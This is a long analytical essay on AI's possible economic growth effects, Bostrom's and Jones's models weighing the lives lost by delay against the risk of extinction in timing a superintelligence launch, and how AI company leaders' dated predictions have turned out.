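How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. The elasticity is high for tea and coffee but low for bricks and bricklayers, since a builder with any number of bricks still needs people to lay them. When it is below 1, the economy cannot do without any of its tasks, and even an infinite supply of some of them leaves total output finite.

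The arithmetic is simplest when the elasticity is one half. Let X be the output of the tasks that AI takes over and Z the output of all the others, with a and b as their weights. Total output Y then follows this rule:

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

If the X tasks account for a share s of all costs, a/X is the same share of 1/Y. If AI then does these tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, X becomes infinite, a/X falls to zero, and 1/Y falls to (1 − s) times its previous value. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). This is Amdahl's law again, with shares of cost in place of shares of time.

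Software is about 2% of the US economy. By this formula, free and unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer, while making half the economy free would double output.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the general formula, in which output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which makes the gains smaller still.

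| Share of the economy that becomes free | Output at elasticity 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The second row is Jones and Tonetti's rough stand-in for all the work a person could do remotely on a computer. Conversable Economist, written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's latest article on the subject, gives the same 19% gain but attributes it to replacing 50% of economic inputs. The formula gives 19% for replacing half of labour, or a third of the economy.

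These are one-off gains, so their effect on growth depends on how long they take to arrive. Raising growth from 2% to 10% for ten years would require AI to make 53% of the economy free at an elasticity of 0.5, or 83% at an elasticity of 0.3. Raising it to 20% would require 80% and 98%, respectively. The top of Amodei's range is therefore close to a forecast that AI and robots will do nearly everything within a decade.

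The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, which assumes that the people whose work AI has taken over do nothing else. Suppose that AI makes half of the economy free at an elasticity of one half, and that all the workers and capital it replaces move into the other half and stay as productive as before. The other half would then double its output, and total output would quadruple. Retraining a programmer as an electrician takes time, but over ten or twenty years many people would change jobs, and young people would train for different ones.

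The history of computers suggests that the elasticity is well below 1. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) shows that computing's share of the US economy has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since the 1980s. If cheap computing could easily replace other things, businesses would have switched to it on a huge scale, and its share would have soared.

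### How slowly the links might give way

To see how growth might change from year to year, Jones and Tonetti built a simulation in which machines gradually take over tasks, including research tasks, and each new idea makes more automation worthwhile. They based it on US history since 1950, which required estimating how much work machines had taken over in each decade. Nobody had recorded this, so they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, which they describe as a "heroic measurement". They estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity. Under other assumptions, the loss is as low as 57%.

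The simulation uses two sets of numbers. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. Growth in this cautious version eventually approaches 19% a year, near the top of Amodei's range, but only after a very long time.

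In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. In the version Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13% in 2040. This is within Amodei's range, although the simulation starts with 4.7% growth in 2020, a pace the United States has not sustained this decade.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even this is too slow. It expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links.

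Jones and Tonetti make almost the same assumption as Erdil and Besiroglu about how quickly ideas get harder to find. But GATE's starting settings amount to an elasticity of substitution between work tasks of about 0.6, twice the figure that Jones and Tonetti use, and its simulated AI takes over those tasks much sooner. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth could explode once machines had taken over the last essential task, so the most important question is how long that would take.

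Their examples of work that people may keep for decades include calming a patient with dementia during a confused night, rewiring an old building and teaching a kindergarten class. Jones also mentions self-driving cars, which are still far from universal more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. Amodei replies that AI companies find out what each model does badly and train the next one to do it better, often within months, and that powerful AI would speed up robotics as well. His example is image generators, which used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers. That problem was fixed quickly in software, but robots that can rewire a house also need factories to build them and people willing to let them in.

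Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but he worries about the order in which its benefits and dangers will arrive. In a 2026 working paper, he argues that weak links delay the benefits but may bring the dangers forward. Most of the chain has to improve before the economy grows much faster, whereas a criminal with a superhuman AI programmer needs to break only one link, such as the financial system. If Jones is right, companies that hurry would expose people to the risks years before most of the growth arrived.

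### What has happened so far

Software is a good place to look for early effects, because AI is better at programming than at most other work. An MIT Sloan article of September 2026 reports that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Weak links would explain this. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code and test the product. If these stages follow one another and AI speeds up only the coding, the two percentages would be consistent with coding making up about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by no more than about 56%. This is only a rough fit, since 180% was the largest effect found, and AI is starting to review and test code too.

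The study is also relevant to Acemoglu's calculation, because the saving would be much larger if measured by lines of code than by the number of programs people use. GDP is closer to the second measure.

Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, because they miss most of the income that Nvidia earns in the United States. Nvidia designs the chips that most AI companies use but has other companies manufacture them. The understatement could grow to 2 points a year by 2028.

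A correction of 0.3 points is too small to bring ordinary growth anywhere near 10%. It also concerns money from selling equipment for AI rather than the benefit of using AI. Amodei notes that AI data centres already account for a substantial part of US growth, but building many data centres raises growth during construction whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. Rising productivity in hospitals, shops and building firms, which buy AI rather than supply it, would be better evidence for his forecast.

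Slow progress so far doesn't rule out a later acceleration. According to Jones, electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. In the slow version of his simulation with Tonetti, growth looks the same for the first 75 years whether it ends in explosion or stagnation, so current growth figures are weak evidence for either side. A better early sign would be how many entire jobs, rather than parts of jobs, companies hand over to AI.

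### Who would receive the gains

An economy can grow by 10% a year while most people's incomes stay the same. Economists divide national income into the share that goes to workers and the share that goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software. According to Jones and Tonetti, the workers' share in US private business fell from 67% in 2000 to 58% in 2023, and most of that fall happened before chatbots existed.

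In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, the future split of income between capital and workers depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, capital's share rises to 100%. If a few essential tasks always need people, capital's share eventually falls to zero and workers receive nearly all income. This happens because once everything machines can do is almost free, people spend their money on human work, which is still scarce.

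Wages can also rise while labour's share of income falls, if the economy grows enough. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that full automation raises growth and lowers that share, while wages may rise or fall.

Jones distinguishes between automating most of a job's tasks and automating all of them. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. An Uber driver has fewer other tasks left to do if the car can drive itself.

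Amodei expects AI to replace people in more jobs, as with the driver. He writes that when machines did 90% of the work on a farm, farmers could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and people who left farming found work in factories. He doubts that this will happen again. AI is improving at finance, consulting and law at the same time, so someone who loses a job in one cannot easily move to another, and AI may be just as good at whatever new jobs appear. Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, since even a superior AI gains by concentrating on what it does best and leaving the rest to people. Amodei answers that if AI were thousands of times more productive, the effort of dealing with people could outweigh the gain, and that even if it didn't, wages could be very low.

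The evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Beginners often do the routine parts of a job, which are the easiest to hand to AI, so they would plausibly be affected first. But companies may also have hired too many young programmers in the boom after the pandemic, or stopped hiring because of what they expect AI to do. The gap may be a temporary problem for one generation or the start of a much larger change.

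Amodei also worries about how wealthy the richest people could become. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was equal to about 2% of US GDP in his day. The same share today would be around $600 billion, and Elon Musk had about $700 billion in January 2026, before AI had much effect on the economy. Amodei can imagine AI companies and their suppliers taking in about $3 trillion a year and their owners becoming trillionaires. He argues that the danger at that point would be a few people rich enough to control government policy, rather than taxes that discourage innovation.

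In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warns of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". To slow job losses, he proposes that governments pay part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, give tax breaks to employers who avoid layoffs, and fund training. If demand for human work falls permanently, governments could give everyone an investment account, so that people own some of the capital and share in its growing income, or provide a basic income financed by taxes on the relevant companies or higher taxes on capital gains.

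An older proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2020) by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, relies on companies rather than governments. It suggests that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if these ever become enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's total output. Such a promise costs a company little while nobody knows which one will earn such profits. But it may be hard to enforce against a company that powerful, and it does nothing for people who lose their jobs before any company makes that much.

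Under most of these plans, who benefits also depends on which country the money is in. A tax on American AI companies would first fund benefits for Americans, because they elect the government that collects it. Amodei's "dream scenario" of 20% growth was about poor countries, which have few AI companies to tax. Those countries would have to get their share through cheaper technology or through aid that voters elsewhere agree to give.

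## Nick Bostrom's argument that delay costs lives

If superintelligence would cure most diseases, people will die while they wait for it. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book warned about losing control of AI, makes the most careful version of this argument for hurrying. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that launching superintelligence could be a good bet for people alive today even if it were quite likely to kill them all.

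About 170,000 people die every day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. He thinks building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, to which other writers have compared it. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, but a patient who refuses a bypass still has a failing heart, so it may be sensible to risk dying in surgery for the chance of many healthy years.

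In the paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a "person-affecting" view. He does not present this as the whole of ethics, and he warns that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### The simplest case

The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If that chance never rose with age, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

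Now suppose that a launch either achieves this or kills everyone at once, with probability x. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. It would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, and to 20% if it added 10. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, which few people propose. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

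### How long to wait

The more useful question is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom's next model weighs one against the other. Let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r the rate at which safety work shrinks that chance. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying now (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the chance after a successful launch (0.07%). Waiting is worthwhile as long as:

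p > (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If the risk of dying in a failed launch is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it to 18%, a gain of 2 percentage points. During that year, each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying of something else. Those who die lose the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 80%, so the expected loss is also about 2 percentage points. Because the gain and the loss nearly cancel, the optimal wait in the model is only eight months.

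| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the top right corner, but his formula gives 31.4.)

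In Bostrom's model, long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very fast, a year or two is enough. If it hardly improves, waiting achieves little, and the model's optimal choice is to launch even at a 50% risk of killing everyone.

These waits are too short because the model spreads a 40-year life expectancy evenly over time, so that 2.5% of people die every year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of the people alive. Most people who have 40 years left are in little danger of dying in the next few. With a death rate of 0.8%, the formula gives a wait of about 11 years in the 20% example instead of eight months, by which time the risk would be about 6%. The true wait is slightly shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. The 97% limit does not change,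 since it depends on how long people live in total.

### Three adjustments

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three ways. One is to value each year of life 3% less than the year before, because many people care less about the distant future. In the simplest case, the 1,400 years become worth about 33 and the 40 years about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure applies only if people value a year of life in the thirty-first century as much as next year.

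His second adjustment assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which favours launching sooner. The third allows for people's dislike of risk. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. The table shows how the recommended wait changes as he adds each assumption, in the case where the risk falls by 10% a year.

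| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life also becomes twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People also dislike risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom bases the model's risk aversion on research into health decisions, but it is still mild. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40% chance of dying immediately in exchange for a 60% chance of doubling the value of the life ahead. Many people would surely turn that down. Even with all three adjustments, if the risk starts at 50%, the best delay in the model is 8.4 years, and the system launched then would have about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

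### Why he prefers a short pause at the end

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to improve in a burst once AGI exists, because researchers could then examine the real system and use it to help with their work. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI becomes available, then 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk would fall by roughly half in the first 16 months.

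If AGI were available today and the slower of the middle rates applied, Bostrom would pause for about 16 months at a starting risk of 20% or 50%, and for 6.3 years at a risk of 80% or more. These pauses end exactly when he assumes that safety work slows down, so their lengths mostly reflect the schedule he chose, and nobody knows the real schedule.

The same reasoning can favour going faster before AGI arrives. In one example, AGI is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and an immediate launch would carry a 50% risk. If developers could reach AGI at once, the best course in Bostrom's model would be to do so and then pause for 16 months. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

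He also considers the case where nobody knows the risk but researchers can test for it. It is then better to launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and late if it keeps failing than to fix the launch date in advance. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Computer chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly once it ended. A temporary ban might become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use up its lead taking extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he adds that nobody is clearly ahead and any lead amounts to a few months.

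Others who discussed the paper left out much of this detail. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in *Import AI 445* (2026) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he mentioned that a pause near the end might make sense. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read it as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent". He is 58, so on Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from speed than most people.

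### Future generations

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* instead considered how delay would affect everyone who might ever live. He now summarises the paper as showing that even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

Suppose, for example, that humanity could last another million years. A ten-year delay would lose one part in 100,000 of that future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save one part in 100, which is a thousand times more. On this view, almost any useful safety work is worth waiting for, and the deaths during the delay, however sad, hardly affect the total.

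McAleese (2022), however, notes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so waiting could raise the total risk of extinction. Delay helps only if the risk from AI is large compared with these other risks. Even someone who cares only about the distant future would therefore not wait forever.

Most people's views probably lie between the two extremes, and a small move away from the person-affecting view greatly lengthens the delay. In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran Bostrom's first timing model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120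 years to 1,008, and the chance of extinction at launch drops from about 19% to 6%.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, made the harshest criticism in that discussion. He compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of a sociopath who would kill others to avoid dying. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. He also suggested asking a politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out their lives happily. Nearly any politician would call that a catastrophe, though on a strict person-affecting view nobody would have lost any years of life.

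Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold this view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a sensible mixture of views, and that it helps to study one part at a time. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in thousands of years. Another participant pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people did not see human extinction as uniquely bad. These replies make a fair case that people care less about the distant future than some philosophers do, but the 11-year result requires only that people care about it somewhat.

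### How much risk is wealth worth?

Bostrom's argument depends mainly on longer lives. Charles Jones, the economist behind the "weak links" argument, has studied how much risk of extinction a society should accept to become richer. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, he began with rough calculations out of curiosity, and the results surprised him. An economics journal published his working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

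In Jones's first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year it runs. Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The yearly cost of the risk is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so the society should use the AI. If the risk were 2% a year, the cost would be 12% and the society should switch the AI off immediately. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", yet the answer depends on which one is used.

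At a risk of 1%, the society should still stop at some point, because as people get richer they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can never exceed a certain limit.

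With γ at 1, the society should run the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer, and there would be a one-in-three chance that everyone died along the way. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start. It also allows for AI that makes people infinitely rich, and for AI that halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk that the society should accept.

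| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The 7.1% for infinite wealth follows from a limit on how much money can add to the value of life. When γ is 2, life today is worth 6 units and can never be worth more than 7. A gamble that turns 6 into either 7 or nothing is worth taking if the chance of nothing is below one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would have delivered half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

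Jones thinks a γ of 1 gives unappealing results, because it implies that a society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth. Most research in economics uses higher values. If he is right, the growth Amodei describes would justify a risk of a few per cent at most, and only the promised medical benefits could justify more. A longer life does not lose its value as extra money does, and Jones points out that it comes "in the same units" as the risk of dying.

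He also finds that if the society gives much more weight to the future, and AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% (with γ at 2 and infinite wealth). But if AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. This rise seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*.

The contradiction arises because Jones's model lets society use the AI only now or never, so refusing it means short lives for everyone who will ever be born. If society could wait and launch a safer system later, nearly all of those future people would still get their longer lives. Jones himself says it may be best to delay until the risk cannot fall any further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include such pauses. After Houlden corrected a coding error in 2025, the extended model's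 results favoured a pause in some cases.

### Who gets to decide

In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a heart patient can choose whether to have an operation, while superintelligence would affect everyone at once, including people who had refused it. Bostrom's model, he said, gives that choice to a social planner. He added that people want things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that a doctor can study the risks of an operation without making the decision for the patient. He also expects that whatever process settles the timing of superintelligence will not be very legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to know whether to push for an earlier or later date.

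This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but people of different ages would disagree about the result even if they accepted all of its assumptions. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, people would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries today. Someone who is already in that group would be no less likely to die in the year after the launch than in the year before it, so in the basic model they lose almost nothing by waiting for now. An 80-year-old has perhaps a 5% chance of dying within a year, and if safety improves by 10% a year, under the formula they should accept a risk of up to about 32% rather than wait.

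Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch superintelligence earlier. But a failed launch would also kill the young, who would have had decades left without a launch. Doctors don't usually let one patient's need justify a dangerous operation on another who would rather wait. Bostrom also considers what people should prefer if they care about their own prospects, which may differ from what they would say they prefer. An 80-year-old might want to wait for a grandchild's sake, for example, though Bostrom replies that the grandchild might want to hurry for the grandparent's.

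### Whether longer lives require superintelligence

Bostrom accepts that the argument is weaker if medicine can extend lives without superintelligence. If a treatment for ageing arrived soon, or if people merely became confident that one was coming, they could reasonably wait much longer for safer AI. In one of his examples, the death rate drops to that of a 20-year-old as soon as AGI becomes available but before anyone launches it. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 16 months to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years if people also discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

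Several readers complained that Bostrom treats this as a side case, without estimating how likely it is. Some also mentioned cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would be a good reason to slow down. But he said that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed that research up.

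The specialised systems already used in drug discovery give that hope some support, but they have not come close to stopping ageing. Delays in medicine also weaken the case for hurrying. In Bostrom's model, everyone's death rate falls on the day of the launch. If new treatments then needed ten years of trials, many of the old and sick people whose deaths make the matter urgent would die before the treatments arrived.

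### Guessing the odds

All these models need a probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure. When Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed experts in about 2012–13, the average probability given to an existential catastrophe ranged from 6% in one group to 24% in another, according to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). The survey is too old to be much of a guide to today's systems, but opinions have not converged since. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) runs a model at both 75% and 25% and describes these as scenario inputs, not estimates.

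How much the exact risk matters depends on the death rate. In Bostrom's first timing model, with safety improving by 10% a year, a 6% risk means launching now and a 24% risk means waiting about two and a half years, which is not a huge difference. But with the real death rate of 0.8%, the wait at 24% risk becomes about 12 years. The speed of safety progress is as uncertain as the risk and matters as much. The models are more useful for finding which facts would change the answer than for setting a date.

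The models also count a failed launch as death, with a value of zero, but some outcomes could be worse than death. One commenter argued that if a few powerful people controlled superintelligence, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If some failures would be worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower. Bostrom points out an error in the other direction, since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

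### What is good for people and what is good for a company

None of these calculations includes anyone's profits. Bostrom mentions that some people may want AGI sooner for profit or glory, but he does not count those motives among the interests he weighs. A company's interests differ from the public's in at least two ways. It would not bear most of the losses from a catastrophe its product caused, and it cares a great deal about which company launches first. Gan includes both differences in a model of competing labs, and Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, likewise finds that competitors launch earlier than would be best for society.

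In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. An executive who hopes to live for centuries might therefore take a bigger risk than the public should want, even without the added temptation of a fortune.

Suppose the leading company could spend an extra month testing its system. About 5 million people, or 0.06% of everyone alive, would die in that month. By Bostrom's own reasoning, the delay would still be good for existing people if the tests lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points, which is a very small reduction. Patients would benefit equally whichever company's system found the cure. But the company that delayed could lose a fortune if a rival launched during that month and took most of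 the customers, even if the delay was best for everyone else.

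## The dated predictions of AI company leaders

The argument for hurrying depends on how soon superintelligence could arrive. If it were 50 years away, an extra month of testing would do a company little harm, and no one who is 80 today would live to benefit, however fast the companies worked. AI company leaders have made many dated predictions, and some of those dates had passed by December 2026.

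| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any human around the end of 2025 | People still did much intellectual work better at that date | Missed |
| Altman, September 2024 | "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days" | About 800 days had passed | Too vague |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in "another two years, three years, maybe four years" | The earliest date is March 2027 | Undecided |
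| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | AI wrote most of the code at the major AI companies by June 2026 | Late |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be "writing essentially all of the code" in twelve months | True of some engineers, but not of whole companies | Missed |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | AI solved several famous mathematical problems | Met |
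| Altman, October 2025 | "Plausible" that OpenAI will have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 | OpenAI announced one on 6 September | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
| Altman, October 2025 | "Plausible" that OpenAI will have "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 | OpenAI reports strong progress | Undecided |

Of the five predictions that have come due, two came true, one came true late and two failed. The full set of eight predictions is small, and people remember bold predictions better than cautious ones. All eight are about what AI can do, not whether it makes anyone healthier or richer.

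### Superintelligence and AGI

Musk's prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, cites an April 2024 news report that he expected AI to be smarter than any human around the end of 2025. More than six months after that date, OpenAI's AI agents still needed a lot of human steering on complex research tasks, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

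Altman's prediction that superintelligence could arrive in a "few thousand days" is better known and harder to score. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024) reported it in September 2024. Two thousand days from then would end in March 2030, and three thousand in December 2032. But Altman wrote only that this was "possible", and his full sentence, which VentureBeat quotes, adds that "it may take longer", so no arrival date, however late, would prove him wrong.

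Altman told a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI surpasses humans (Fortune, 2026). This threshold is a weak test if a chief executive can declare it crossed in an interview. In 2025 he had called AGI "not a super-useful term", according to Lockwood's list of past forecasts.

Amodei's dates have moved less. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he predicted with 70 to 80% confidence that it would arrive in two to four years. In January 2026 Semafor reported that he thought it could be two years away. An arrival in early 2028 would be consistent with all three predictions.

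He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had improved about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", though he might not have predicted how it would go with code. In a two-year forecast, an error of two years is as long as the forecast itself.

### How much code AI writes

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. If he meant all the world's software, he was wrong, since most programmers in 2025 used AI only as an assistant or not at all.

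His prediction was more accurate if he meant companies like his own. The six months he gave ended in September 2025. Around then, 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool estimated how much faster AI made them, and the median answer was only 1.25 times, according to an August 2026 review by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. By April 2026, the average answer in a staff survey was 4 times.

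In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a note on another figure from Anthropic, which reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. If they wrote no more by hand than before, AI produced at least seven-eighths of it, or 88%. Anthropic therefore probably got close to 90%, though up to ten months late. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, argued from the same figure that coding agents make an individual researcher more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but far less than eightfold.

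### Discoveries in mathematics

Altman did not define the "novel insights" he predicted. On a strict reading, AI would have to solve problems that had stumped experts for decades, and it did so repeatedly in 2026.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down under the equations that describe how fluids move. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the answer in 88 hours. Under a smooth outside force, the equations can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. A computer has checked the proof.

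More followed in November. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blow-up can happen with no outside force. Terence Tao (2026) described it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Another proof, found with AI, established the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem open since the late 1970s.

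Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If he is right, September's proof is weaker evidence that AI can have ideas of its own. This doubt doesn't apply to a result in computer science. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster way to find the lowest-weight network connecting a set of points and credited the main ideas entirely to AI.

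Altman also predicted that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. Factory robots have done such tasks since the 1960s, so almost any outcome would fit the prediction.

### OpenAI's research intern

Altman announced the intern and researcher targets in October 2025 (quoted in Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

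OpenAI wrote this definition, made the measurements and announced its own success. By its figures, agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff until June 2026, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, well short of a few days, people intervened at least once in more than half. Agents did very little high-level planning.

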